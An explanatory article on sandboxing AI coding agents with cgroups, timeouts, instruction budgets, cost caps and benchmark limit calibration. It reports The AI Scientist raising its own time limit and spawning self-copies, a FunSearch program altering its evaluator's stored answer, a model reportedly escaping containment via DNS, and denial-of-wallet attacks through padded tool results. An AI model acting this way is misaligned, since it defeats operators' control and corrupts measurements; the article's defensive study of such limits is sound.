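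A training experiment shows how easily an agent can reach such limits without an attacker. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to solve puzzles in which a weakly encrypted message hides a short text. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The model could send Python code to a server up to four times per attempt. It received 0.5 points if the code ran without an error and a full point for the correct text.

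The model once wrote code to put every six-character ASCII string into a list. The server ran the code without any check, and the container ran out of memory and crashed. Counting only the 95 printable characters, there are 95^6 such strings, or about 735 billion. At roughly 60 bytes per string in Python, the list would need 44 terabytes. With lower-case letters alone, it would need more than 18 gigabytes.

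Muzsai and colleagues recommend timeouts, memory limits and a list of permitted instructions. A memory limit would not stop a slightly improved version of the same script that tries the strings one at a time without storing them. At a million strings per second, that version would run for eight and a half days using only a few megabytes of memory, and only a time limit would stop it.

The server kept the model's variables from one call to the next. If those variables are in the same process as the new code, an out-of-memory kill protects the host but destroys them. With `RLIMIT_AS`, the kernel instead refuses the oversized request, Python raises an ordinary exception, and the server can pass the message on to the model. The cap has to be high because it also counts addresses that Python and its libraries reserve but don't use.

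Muzsai and colleagues don't report how many crashes occurred. They report that hints often led smaller models to run exhaustive searches that used up the memory, and argue that hints therefore lowered the scores of small models that could run code. Their results support this only in part. With hints, Llama-3.1-8B solved seven of 50 puzzles instead of five, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B fell from nine to six. Differences of two or three puzzles could easily be due to chance.

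### What the counters reveal

The kernel must count resource use to enforce limits, and a monitor can read the counts even if the program never reaches a limit. `memory.peak` holds the highest memory use since the cgroup was created, including a spike that a monitor checking once a second would miss. `pids.peak` holds the highest number of processes. `memory.events` records how many times the group exceeded its soft memory limit, how many times it approached its hard limit, and how many of its processes were killed because memory ran out.

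These counts can help the agent as well as the operator. After an out-of-memory kill, the command's exit status shows only that a signal ended it. A harness that also reads `memory.events` can report that the command exceeded its memory limit of, for example, 500 megabytes. The agent can then process a large file in pieces instead of running the same command again.

For processor time, `cpu.stat` records how many periods have passed and in how many of them the kernel paused the group. A minute has 600 periods of 100 milliseconds. A script stuck in an endless loop and limited to half a core reaches its quota in nearly all of them, while a script waiting for a download reaches it in almost none. But a long, useful calculation produces the same numbers as the endless loop, so a high count justifies a closer look but not killing the script.

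High memory use is similarly ambiguous. In Heo's example, a program that saves data from the network to a file can fill all available memory with cached data, yet run just as well with little. A more useful measure is how much programs have to wait because memory is short. Heo's text still describes this measure as missing, but the kernel now provides it through pressure stall information, which Weiner (2018) documents in *PSI*. The kernel separately records the share of time that tasks spend waiting for memory, processor time and disk traffic, averaged over 10, 60 and 300 seconds.

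It reports two figures, "some" and "full". Suppose two busy processes in a group run for ten seconds. One waits three seconds for memory and the other waits two, and their waits overlap for one second. At least one process is waiting for four of the ten seconds, so "some" is 40%. Both are waiting during the one-second overlap, when the group gets no work done, so "full" is 10%. A high value of "full" over a longer period means that the group spends its time moving data in and out of memory instead of computing.

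A monitor can have the kernel notify it when, for instance, tasks have waited 150 milliseconds for memory within one second, so it doesn't have to keep reading these files. Each cgroup has its own pressure files, so the monitor can identify which agent is short of memory. The notifications work better for memory shortages that build slowly than for sudden ones. Zheng and colleagues argue in *AgentCgroup* that tools relying on them react too slowly to agents' memory bursts of one or two seconds.

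### Testing the limits

An operator can easily assume a limit is in force when the container started without one, the program runs as root, or the quota covers the wrong filesystem. The SandboxEval tests by Rabin and colleagues can expose such mistakes. Seven of the tests concern dangerous operations such as occupying the processor and flooding the network.

Running these tests for real in a badly configured environment could cause the damage they are meant to detect, so Rabin and colleagues replaced the riskier actions with harmless substitutes. To test whether a program could fill the disk, for example, they checked whether it could write random bytes to various directories. To test whether it could change files, they only checked access rights. They also had three versions of Code Llama write tests, but only about 16% of the output was valid Python as it stood, so they used their handwritten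 tests instead.

The Dyff platform runs each job with resource limits, a timeout and almost no network access. All seven dangerous operations and all eight attempts at outside communication returned "denied" there. On a researcher's laptop, the communication tests and the attempt to shut the machine down succeeded. A "denied" result covers any test that didn't produce the expected outcome, including one that failed because the test itself was faulty. Success on the laptop rules out that explanation for these tests. Rabin and colleagues report no such comparison for filling the disk or occupying the processor.

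"Denied" is also a weaker restriction for resources than for network connections. A Dyff user may still run heavy calculations for a long time, but only within the container's share of resources. Programs could also write to the temporary directory, so the substitute test doesn't show how much they could store there before something stopped them.

An operator can test a specific limit more directly on a disposable machine. If `pids.max` is set to 512, a script can try to start 600 processes that sleep. The kernel should refuse the last ones, and the counter in `pids.events` should rise. If the attempts fail but the counter stays at zero, something other than the intended limit stopped them.

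### What remains uncounted or shared

A working limit covers only the usage that the kernel charges to the right cgroup, and Heo calls the tracking of memory "not completely water-tight". If two agents use the same area of memory, such as the cached contents of a large file, the kernel charges it to one of them, and which one is unpredictable. Disk writes can also be charged to the wrong cgroup, because the kernel often holds the data in memory and writes it out later. On filesystems without the necessary support, the kernel attributes these delayed writes to the root cgroup, where no agent's limit applies. Ext4, XFS and Btrfs are among the filesystems with that support, but the kernel may still charge the wrong cgroup if several write to the same file. Giving each agent a separate working folder on a supported filesystem avoids most of these errors.

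An agent's cgroup limits don't cover work that the agent hands to a service already running on the machine. If a script sends a demanding query to a local database, the kernel counts the resources used against the database's cgroup. The same happens if a background service starts a new process on request, because that process is the service's child, not the script's. Operators can close this gap by limiting the service as well or by keeping the agent from reaching it.

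A newer controller, `dmem`, limits how much of a graphics card's memory a cgroup may occupy, but Heo's documentation lists no controller for the card's computing time. A program with a small amount of graphics memory could therefore keep the card busy for hours. If agents share graphics cards, the operator has to divide them another way, such as by giving each agent a whole card for a fixed time.

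The kernel also cannot count resources used on other machines. A request of a few hundred bytes can start a large calculation in a cloud service while using almost no resources on the agent's machine. Muzsai and colleagues add that an agent with network tools could overload an outside service unintentionally, although theirs never tried to contact one. Such use has to be limited elsewhere, either in a proxy that caps how many requests an agent may send or at the service itself, through a spending limit on the agent's account.

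## Timeouts, instruction budgets and stopping a run

A program can stay within its limits on memory, processes and disk and still run for days. The operator therefore also has to limit its time, and the harness needs a reliable way to stop the program and everything it has started. Instead of seconds, a language runtime can count instructions, and a harness can count model queries, dollars or tokens (the word fragments in which model providers measure text).

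### Elapsed time and processor time

Elapsed time is the time that passes on a clock while a program runs. Processor time is the total time that all processor cores spend running it. Two programs that each run for ten seconds can use very different amounts of processor time.

| Program running for 10 seconds | Processor time |
|---|---|
| One busy loop | 10 seconds |
| Four busy threads on four free cores | 40 seconds |
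| Four busy threads sharing one core | 10 seconds |
| A program that sleeps or waits for a reply | Almost none |

A limit on elapsed time stops any program that fails to finish, whether it is in an endless loop, waiting for a server that never answers, or deadlocked, with two threads each waiting for the other. A limit on processor time would let the last two wait indefinitely, because waiting uses almost no processor time. However, it stops heavy computation sooner when the work runs on several cores. With a limit of 20 processor-seconds, four busy threads on four cores stop after five seconds.

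Processor time is also a fairer measure than elapsed time on a crowded machine. A test suite that needs 30 seconds on one core takes a minute when other processes use half of that core's time. An elapsed limit of 45 seconds would then kill the suite even though it is working normally.

The programming guide *Running Untrusted Python Code* uses both a two-second timeout in the parent program and `RLIMIT_CPU`, which caps the script's processor time. It also limits memory and file size, because a script can do a lot of damage in two seconds. Printed output needs a separate cap. If a harness collects the output in memory, a script that prints a gigabyte per second can fill two gigabytes of the harness's memory before the timeout, and the script's own limits don't cover that memory.

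A monitor can read the total processor time used by a tree of processes from the cgroup's `cpu.stat` file. The `cpu.max` setting limits only the rate of use, and no cgroup setting ends a group at a chosen total, so the monitor has to kill the group itself. If it reads the file once a second and the group is using four cores, the group can overshoot the limit by about four processor-seconds.

### Ending a program and its children

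When a deadline passes, a well-designed harness stops the program in stages. For example, a test command might have a 60-second limit and a five-second grace period.

1. After 60 seconds, the harness sends SIGTERM, a signal that asks the program to exit. The program can catch the signal, save its results and delete its temporary files.
2. The harness waits for up to five seconds. If the program exits in that time, no force is necessary.
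3. After 65 seconds, the harness sends SIGKILL, which a program cannot catch or ignore, and the kernel ends the process. This can still take a while if the process is in the middle of certain kernel operations, such as a read from a network disk that has stopped responding.
4. The harness collects the exit status and tells the model that the command ran out of time. Without that message, the model may take the missing result for a crash and run the same command again.

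Some library functions leave most of this to the programmer. Python's `communicate`, which the guide uses for its two-second limit, raises an exception when the time is up but doesn't end the script, so the harness has to end it.

A signal to one process reaches only that process. If the harness kills only the shell at the root of a tool call, the test runner and its 20 workers keep using memory and processor time, and the kernel assigns the orphaned runner a new parent. The remaining processes may also hold the output channel open. A harness that reads until the end of the output then hangs, even though its timeout killed the shell.

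Linux can send a signal to a whole process group, but a child process can move to a group of its own, as background services routinely do. A harness could instead list all descendants and kill them one at a time, but a new process may start between the listing and the last kill.

Cgroups close this gap. When the harness writes 1 to the file `cgroup.kill`, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in that cgroup and the cgroups below it, including any that start during the kill. The file offers only this forced kill, so the harness has to send the signal requesting a clean exit first. It can then check `cgroup.events` to see whether any live process remains. This check would prevent the failure that Li and colleagues found in their tests, where Claude Code's stop command reported success while its target was still running.

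Ending a container normally has the same effect, because the kernel kills all the other processes in the container when its first process ends. However, SIGTERM often fails to end that first process, which ignores the signal unless it has set up a handler for it, and a plain script usually hasn't. Docker's stop command then waits for its full grace period, ten seconds by default, before it sends SIGKILL. A small start-up program that passes signals on to the script avoids the delay.

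### Fuel and epochs

A language runtime can also limit a program from within. A runtime such as Wasmtime translates WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, into machine code before running it, so it can add its own checks to that code. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two mechanisms, fuel and epochs.

Fuel is a budget of instructions. In outline, the counting works like this:

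```
fuel = 10,000
for each stretch of code without a branch:
    fuel = fuel - cost of its instructions
at the start of each function and of each pass through a loop:
    if fuel has run out: interrupt the program
```

Crabbox measures a program's execution in units of fuel. According to its documentation, most instructions use one unit, while some that only structure the code use none. A program can run forever only by looping or calling functions repeatedly, so it cannot avoid the fuel checks. If each pass through an endless loop uses five units, a budget of 10,000 units allows about 2,000 passes, regardless of the machine's speed.

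Given the same fuel, Wasmtime interrupts a program at the same place every time, which helps developers reproduce a failed run. According to Crabbox, this is guaranteed only if each run uses the same program, Wasmtime version, input files and other outside inputs, including the time and random numbers.

Fuel slows programs down more than epochs do. With epochs, a separate thread in the host program increases a shared counter at intervals, and the WebAssembly program compares the counter with its deadline. This slows the program by around 10%, according to Wasmtime. Because the counter depends on elapsed time, the same program may finish on one run and reach its deadline on the next.

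Shorter intervals between increases also make the time limit more precise. Suppose the counter increases once a second and a program's deadline is the next increase. If the program starts 0.9 seconds after the last increase, it has only 0.1 seconds to run. If the counter instead increases every 0.1 seconds and the deadline is ten increases away, the program gets between 0.9 and 1 second.

Under either mechanism, the host can end the program or pause it. A paused program returns control to the host, which may resume it later. An operator can therefore use fuel as a soft limit, for example by granting another 10,000 units while the program is still producing output.

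### Loop limits in a restricted interpreter

The STELP engine steps through a Python program statement by statement, so it can count loop passes without translating the program to WebAssembly. The configuration that Shinde and colleagues tested limited a run to 100,000 passes per loop, five levels of loop nesting, a call stack 20 deep and 200 milliseconds. Before running a program, the engine also rejected any `while True` loop. This rule is easy to check, but it rules out many correct programs that leave such a loop with a `break`.

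STELP stopped 311 of the 470 unsafe samples because they called a function that was not on the permitted list. The `while True` rule stopped 70, and the overall timeout stopped 19, including deadlocks and less obvious endless loops. Another 11 exceeded the stack depth limit, and two exceeded the nesting depth limit.

The breakdown lists no sample that STELP stopped for reaching 100,000 passes. The timeout may have come first, because a program would have to finish each pass in two microseconds to reach 100,000 within 200 milliseconds, and that is very little time for an interpreter that itself runs in Python. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the timeout and the list of permitted functions than for the cap on passes.

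On the same samples, Meta's static scanner CodeShield blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones. CodeShield does not cover endless loops. The comparison somewhat favours STELP, because Shinde and colleagues chose its permissions to suit the harmless samples in this test and made no such adjustment for CodeShield.

The time limit would also stop some legitimate programs. In a separate speed test on 262 programs, STELP added 4.9 milliseconds on average, but the worst-affected program took 520 milliseconds longer than in ordinary Python. A 200-millisecond limit would have stopped that program before it finished.

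Fuel, epochs and loop counts are checked only in code that the runtime translates or interprets. When a program calls a function in the host or in a library written in C, these checks stop until the call returns. Crabbox warns that fuel covers neither native processor instructions nor time spent in host functions. If an epoch deadline passes during such a call, the runtime interrupts the program only after the call returns. In STELP, sorting a list is one function call, whether the list has ten entries or ten million. Python's signal handlers have the same problem because they run only between Python instructions and cannot interrupt a long calculation in C.

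The remedy is to run the whole runtime in its own process and forcibly kill it from outside when it exceeds a limit on elapsed time. Limiting how much data a program can pass to a host function also helps. For a coding agent, the runtime's internal budgets can only supplement external limits, because compilers, shells and most test tools are native programs that run outside the runtime.

### A budget for the whole task

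A timeout on each command doesn't limit how long the whole task can take. If an agent runs n commands one after another, each with a timeout of t seconds, the commands can take n × t seconds in total without any of them exceeding its limit. With a two-minute timeout and 200 commands, that is six hours and 40 minutes. The number of commands can be large because agents often repeat the same one.

Automatic retries further multiply the time a statement can take. STELP can repeat a failed call to an outside tool, pausing longer before each retry. If a call has a 30-second timeout and four retries, with pauses of one, two, four and eight seconds, the statement that made it can take 165 seconds.

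The harness therefore needs a second clock that starts with the task and keeps running while the model produces text. Before each command, it should set the timeout to the command's usual limit or the time left for the task, whichever is shorter. If the usual limit is ten minutes and the task has four minutes left, the timeout should be four minutes.

*CodeScientist* (2025) presents a system that writes and runs research experiments, with limits on both each round of debugging and each experiment. A debugging round could run for 90 minutes and spend $1 on model use, while the whole experiment was limited to six hours and $10. Four full-length rounds would therefore use up the six hours. Across the study's 250 experiment runs, these limits allowed a total of up to 1,500 hours and $2,500. An operator who cannot afford that needs an additional budget for the whole study.

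A cap on turns (rounds of querying the model and running what it requests) is useful because some tasks never succeed. STELP can return an explanation of each refusal to the model, which then rewrites the program. In the test by Shinde and colleagues, about 90% of the samples were safe after fewer than two retries, but 8% needed more than ten. Without a cap, a harness would keep retrying even when success was unlikely.

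### Paying for the same text again

The cost of a turn usually rises as a task continues. The harness sends the earlier conversation along with every new query, and the provider charges for all of it, although often at a discount for text it has recently processed. Suppose the first query contains P tokens and each tool result adds T. Over N queries, the total input is

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

With P at 2,000 and T at 1,000, ten queries use 65,000 tokens and 100 queries use 5.15 million, almost 80 times as many.

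In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied denial-of-wallet attacks, which exploit this growth to run up a victim's bill. The attacker controls the results of a tool the operator has already approved, such as a document search. Each result looks plausible but contains padding and a suggestion to fetch the next page. The agent's harness stores the padding in the conversation, and the operator pays for it again with every later query. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password or access to the victim's machine.

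Across 243 runs with six families of models, some of them without an attack, a session's total input reached up to 14,293 times the size of its first query. But the most expensive attack session with a listed price cost only $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless session, which had a different task. When Zhang and colleagues compared sessions of exactly four turns, the simplest attack raised the cost by only 25% with one provider and 31% with another. Much of the damage in the longer sessions therefore probably came from keeping the agent running for more turns, which a cap on turns directly limits.

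Their defence checks four quantities before each new query. In the middle of three settings, it stops a session in any of these cases:

- The total input exceeds 50,000 tokens, or a single query exceeds 20,000.
- A query is more than 10,000 tokens longer than the one before, or has grown by more than 2,000 tokens and by more than three times the length of the first query.
- The agent makes more than five tool turns in a row, three calls in one turn or 15 calls in total.
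- The session has cost more than ten cents.

Each of the three settings stopped all 41 recorded attacks, usually because of the sudden growth. Recorded attackers cannot react to the defence, so Zhang and colleagues also constructed seven sessions, most of them designed to stay below the growth limit. The other caps stopped those. The money cap can be slightly late, because it acts only after a query has taken the total over the limit. In the constructed sessions, the cost reached at most 10.5 cents. A harness can avoid the overshoot by reserving a query's highest possible price before sending it.

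The fixed caps did more harm to legitimate work. The limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. When Zhang and colleagues applied this limit only to sessions with suspicious growth, it interrupted none of the workflows, and the defence still stopped all 41 attacks. The ten-cent limit still interrupted seven of the 60 workflows.

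They then tried a budget that could rise to 16 cents once the harness had confirmed progress on the task. The agent finished 22 of 24 workflows with this budget and 13 with the fixed ten-cent budget. They acknowledge that the larger budget alone might explain the difference. Under the fixed budget, nine workflows ran out of money after reaching nine of their ten milestones, so it would help if the harness warned the agent while it can still finish or save its work.

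Another way to save money is to shorten the history. In tests with two providers, keeping all tool results uncut cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or condensing the old ones. When old results were deleted, however, the agent completed only two of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. With short summaries of the facts, it completed ten with one provider and 11 with the other.

Few tool servers enforce any such limit. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 public projects that connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They found a working safeguard in 17 and a limit on cost in one. The harness may still enforce a budget, however. The maintainers of the protocol's Python software replied that limiting what goes back into the conversation is the harness's job. They have a point, because only the harness both has the user's budget and controls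 whether the model is queried again.

### The AI Scientist and its time limit

The agent must also be unable to change its own budget. The best-known failure involves The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI presented in 2024 with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Its agent proposes an idea in machine learning, edits a program to test it, runs the experiment and writes a paper on the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes three kinds of trouble with the code the agent wrote.

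In one run, the agent added a system call that made the experiment program start a copy of itself. Each copy started another, and Python processes accumulated until a person intervened. A timeout that killed only the first process would have left the later copies running. A limit on the number of processes would have stopped the growth, and `cgroup.kill` would have killed the copies.

In another run, the agent changed the program to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model in training) after every update, and the files took up nearly a terabyte. A time limit might eventually have ended this run, but a disk quota is the appropriate control.

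The third problem was that the agent extended its own time limit. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, report that the experiments were limited to two hours. When one ran out of time, the agent edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the program faster.

The two accounts differ on how well the developers had contained the agent. Dharna and colleagues quote the developers as saying they used a controlled sandbox, while *The AI Scientist* acknowledges "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommends containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage. The description in *The AI Scientist* fits the events better, because a sandbox with a sensible storage quota would have blocked a terabyte of checkpoints.

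Sakana AI wrote that the agent had tried to "modify its own code". Critics object that this makes an ordinary edit sound like an escape. The agent's job was to edit `experiment.py`, which it could do up to five times per idea, as *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes. The limit it edited appears to have been in that file. In the version of the software that the developers released, the timeout is in a separate program that runs the experiments, and the agent's instructions don't mention a time limit. The agent explained that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds, so it proposed raising the limit or handling the timeout in some other way.

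The instructions may also explain the self-starting program. According to them, "we" would run a certain command after each change, and the agent could have understood this as a request to include the command in its code. The released logs don't contain these runs, so nobody outside the project can check this explanation.

The objection is convincing about the agent's motives, since nothing in the record indicates that the agent recognised the limit as a rule and decided to evade it. But the operator has the same problem either way, because the agent had permission to change the file that contained the limit.

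A time limit therefore has to be tamper-proof in Anderson's sense, meaning that the agent cannot change the timer or its settings. The agent can set and adjust a shorter timeout in its own code, as long as the outer one stays in force. Fuel also meets this requirement if the runtime works correctly, because a WebAssembly program cannot access the memory where the runtime keeps the counter.

A program that shares memory with its evaluator can also tamper with measurements. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Alex Novikov of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores them. One generated program found where the evaluator kept the correct answer in memory and changed that answer to make the task easier. If the score depended on speed, a program could similarly alter a timer in the same memory to improve its score without running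 faster. To prevent this, the evaluator should measure the time and check the answer in a separate process that receives only the program's output.

### Stopping a whole job

A company that trains models may have to stop thousands of agents on many machines at once. The stop mechanism depends on a network and other software, either of which can fail. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September 2026, when a research model escaped from its restricted training environment through DNS, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

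OpenAI has since built a central system for this purpose. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, presents the system as one of several layers of defence, alongside sandboxes and monitoring. The system connects to every research workload in which a model produces output, including agent runs in training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also stops if the central system breaks down.

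The 35 seconds start at the decision, so they don't include the time it takes to detect a problem and act on it, which was more than a month for the message board at OpenAI. The promise also covers only the model's output. A script that an agent has already started can keep running after the model stops, so the halt order also has to reach the script's cgroup or container. At 100 requests per second, the script could send 3,500 requests in those 35 seconds alone.

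## How tight to set a limit

Operators have to set these limits without knowing which programs the agent will write. If a memory limit is too loose, a runaway script can use most of the machine's memory before the kernel stops it, but if it is too tight, the kernel kills legitimate work, such as a test suite that needs a gigabyte for two seconds. The choice is hard because a coding agent's ordinary commands can also briefly use a lot of memory.

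### Short bursts of memory

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code in containers without resource limits, on 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash and on 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. The harness alone used about 185 MB of memory. Test runs and package installations raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only one or two seconds. In the most extreme task, on a medical imaging library, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB.

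Suppose a machine with 128 GB runs only agents like this one. If the operator reserves peak memory for each agent, about 32 fit, and on average they use 6.5% of the memory reserved for them. If the operator sets each limit at the average, nearly 500 fit. But this task used about 230 MB between bursts, so that limit leaves only 34 MB for a command. A Git operation, which averaged 13.5 MB in these runs, would succeed, but the kernel would kill the first large test run.

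The operator could also set every limit at the peak without reserving that much, and count on few agents bursting at once. Between bursts, 200 such agents use about 46 GB, so the machine has room for some 20 bursts at once. If each agent bursts 2% of the time, independently of the others, an average of four burst at once. But assuming independence is risky because reinforcement learning, for example, often starts many attempts at the same task together, and they may reach their heaviest command at the same time.

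Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, compared both extremes with their own system, which checks before each command whether enough memory is free. On a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory, a batch of bug-fixing tasks took 105.6 minutes when each agent reserved its highest known memory use for its whole lifetime, and 21.3 minutes with their system. A batch of data-analysis tasks took 43.4 minutes without any management and 7.9 minutes with their system, largely because out-of-memory kills and timeouts forced unmanaged tasks to start again.

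Peak memory use in earlier runs is a poor predictor of the peak in the next run. Across the AgentCgroup tasks, peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB and hardly correlated with the number of conversation rounds. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and wrote three different solutions. Retries, up to 56 in a row, make the problem worse because a limit that suits the first attempt may kill the fifth. TenonAgent predicts each command's memory use from the command and the agent's recent actions, but it still missed 17% of the actions that used more than 1 GB.

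Some harmless programs exceed a memory limit only because of how the model wrote them. In *SkillEffect*, Wang and Shi (2026) compared two programs that answered the same question about a table with two million rows. The program that loaded the whole table peaked at 339 MB, while the one that read it in pieces peaked at 70 MB. In another test, when the model received no information about memory, all 16 of its otherwise valid programs used the method that needed more memory. Limits low enough to affect such programs are common. AWS Lambda, a service for running short programs, allots 128 MB by default, which is less than Claude Code's harness uses before it runs anything.

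### Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench

A limit that kills legitimate work also distorts measurements of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports this problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve on the command line. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the memory and processor share that the benchmark specified for its task and killed the container as soon as it exceeded them, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed theirs briefly.

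Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Slightly higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

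Raising the limit to as much as three times the specification mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would not have reached a correct solution anyway. Above three times the specification, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent must have solved tasks that it had previously failed without crashing.

A memory limit can favour one approach to a task over another. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and succeed under the same limit.

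A ceiling at three times the expected use seems to do little harm and is a reasonable starting point, but the right number depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks need less memory. Anthropic also hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies. And a difference within noise doesn't prove that there is no difference. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a version of SWE-bench and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they picked. If two limits are compared using only one run per task, any difference in score may therefore be due to chance.

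### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

The benchmark's maintainers have since revised its limits twice. The version 2.1 notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026) list eight of the 89 tasks whose budget was too small for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the same tasks, found that changing the harness while keeping the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger time budget per task closed the gap. The accuracy had dropped because the slower harness needed more time, but the drop looked like a lack of ability.

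For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers calibrated time, processor and memory limits together. They say they ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose a reasonable setting that did not affect the final scores. Gian Segato, who wrote the Anthropic post, devised the method and ran the calibration. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still hit it sometimes. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

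Checks on individual tasks had missed the shortage. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the benchmark's reviewers, explains that each task had to pass automated checks, trials with live agents and human review before release. One failed trial is not enough to tell whether the agent was unable to do the work or the budget was too small. The reviewers recognised the pattern only when they looked at what agents did across all the tasks. An operator who investigates each killed command separately can easily miss that a limit is too tight.

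### Slowing, freezing and explaining

Even a well-chosen limit will be too loose for a Git command if it also has to cover a test suite. AgentCgroup therefore gives every shell command its own cgroup within the agent's. A wrapper around the shell creates the cgroup when a command starts, records the command's peak memory use, and removes the cgroup when the command ends. The harness's own memory stays outside these cgroups, so the kernel can slow a test run that uses too much memory without slowing the harness. Before running a command, the agent can declare whether it expects the command to need a lot of memory or a little, and the wrapper sets the command's soft limit accordingly.

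When memory runs short, AgentCgroup responds in stages:

1. An eBPF program in the kernel delays further memory allocation by low-priority commands. It reacts within microseconds, whereas a monitor outside the kernel needs tens of milliseconds.
2. If that isn't enough, it freezes them. A frozen process keeps its memory and its place in the program but gets no processor time.
3. If a command still can't continue, or the kernel kills it, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the command's error output. The message might give the peak memory use and suggest running fewer tests at once.

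The message gives the agent the information the model lacked in Wang and Shi's test. Slowing and freezing come before killing because a kill can destroy minutes of an agent's work, and a restarted agent may not find the same solution again.

Zheng and colleagues tested the first stage by replaying three recorded memory traces, one with high priority and two with low. The peaks added up to 1,233 MB, against a total limit of 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the three processes (reported as 66% survival). With it, all three finished after 239 delays, and the high-priority process took 2.8% longer. With 1,300 MB available, the high-priority process's 95th-percentile wait for memory fell by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

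This was a small test of a favourable case. Demand exceeded supply by only 12%, and the low-priority processes could wait until the other process finished and released its memory. If several programs all need more memory and none can finish, slowing them leaves them stuck, still holding the memory they have. The test also used recorded traces instead of live agents, so it doesn't show whether agents would adapt in response to a message. The prototype needs changes to the Linux kernel that were still under review when Zheng and colleagues published their results.

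### Two comparisons with AgentCgroup

AgentCgroup performed poorly in later tests under heavier load. On the 8 GB machine that Zhang and colleagues used for TenonAgent, AgentCgroup took 120.6 minutes for the bug-fixing batch and 293.4 minutes for the data-analysis batch, which was almost seven times as long as the data-analysis batch took without any management. They attribute the delays to excessive queuing, and their measurements suggest that memory held by idle sandboxes is one cause. After a burst of 469 MB, a sandbox waiting for the model's next reply still held about 150 MB, and slowing a process doesn't free such memory. TenonAgent frees it by shutting down idle sandboxes and rebuilding them later, but only if no running process or open connection holds anything the agent will need again.

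*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a different problem with slowing commands down. Some agents measure how fast a program runs and use the result to improve it. If other sandboxes take processor time during the measurement, the agent may reject a good change because it looks slow. Li and colleagues therefore calculated the share of commands that took at most about 10% longer than the slowest of five reference runs with reserved resources. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, 52% to 84% of commands met this limit under AgentCgroup, which was 9% to 42% below the share under TideSand.

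TideSand holds back the model's reply when the machine is busy. The command starts later but runs at nearly full speed, and the wait looks to the agent like a slow model. If a burst still overloads the machine, TideSand returns selected sandboxes to an earlier checkpoint and repeats their commands later. This happened to fewer than 0.5% of commands, but a repeated command would resend any request it had already sent to an outside service.

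The way sandboxes share resources can change benchmark scores substantially. Li and colleagues rescored the same finished solutions on AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up numerical programs. When they admitted sandboxes based on current resource use and did not intervene afterwards, scores differed by an average of 77% from those obtained with reserved resources. With TideSand, the difference was 4%. A few extreme tasks probably account for much of the 77%, since the standard deviation was 278%.

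Neither comparison settles how good AgentCgroup's idea is, since both come from the designers of competing systems. The TideSand test also left out the two features meant to make the slowing and freezing precise. The software could not create a separate cgroup for each command, so the whole sandbox shared one. Li and colleagues also replaced the agent's reaction to the message with a fixed rule that raised a command's allowance after it had been slow for 30 seconds. The results are still good evidence against relying on slowing alone on a crowded machine. A slowed command can also run into its timeout, so the harness should extend the timeout by however long the monitor delayed the command.

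### Measuring, setting and revising

To calibrate limits, the operator can run typical tasks several times on a machine with plenty of free memory, put every command in its own cgroup, and record peak memory, processor time and duration. The temporary memory cap for these runs should be high enough that no legitimate command reaches it. If several commands peak just below the cap, it has restricted their memory use, and the recorded peaks don't show how much memory they need.

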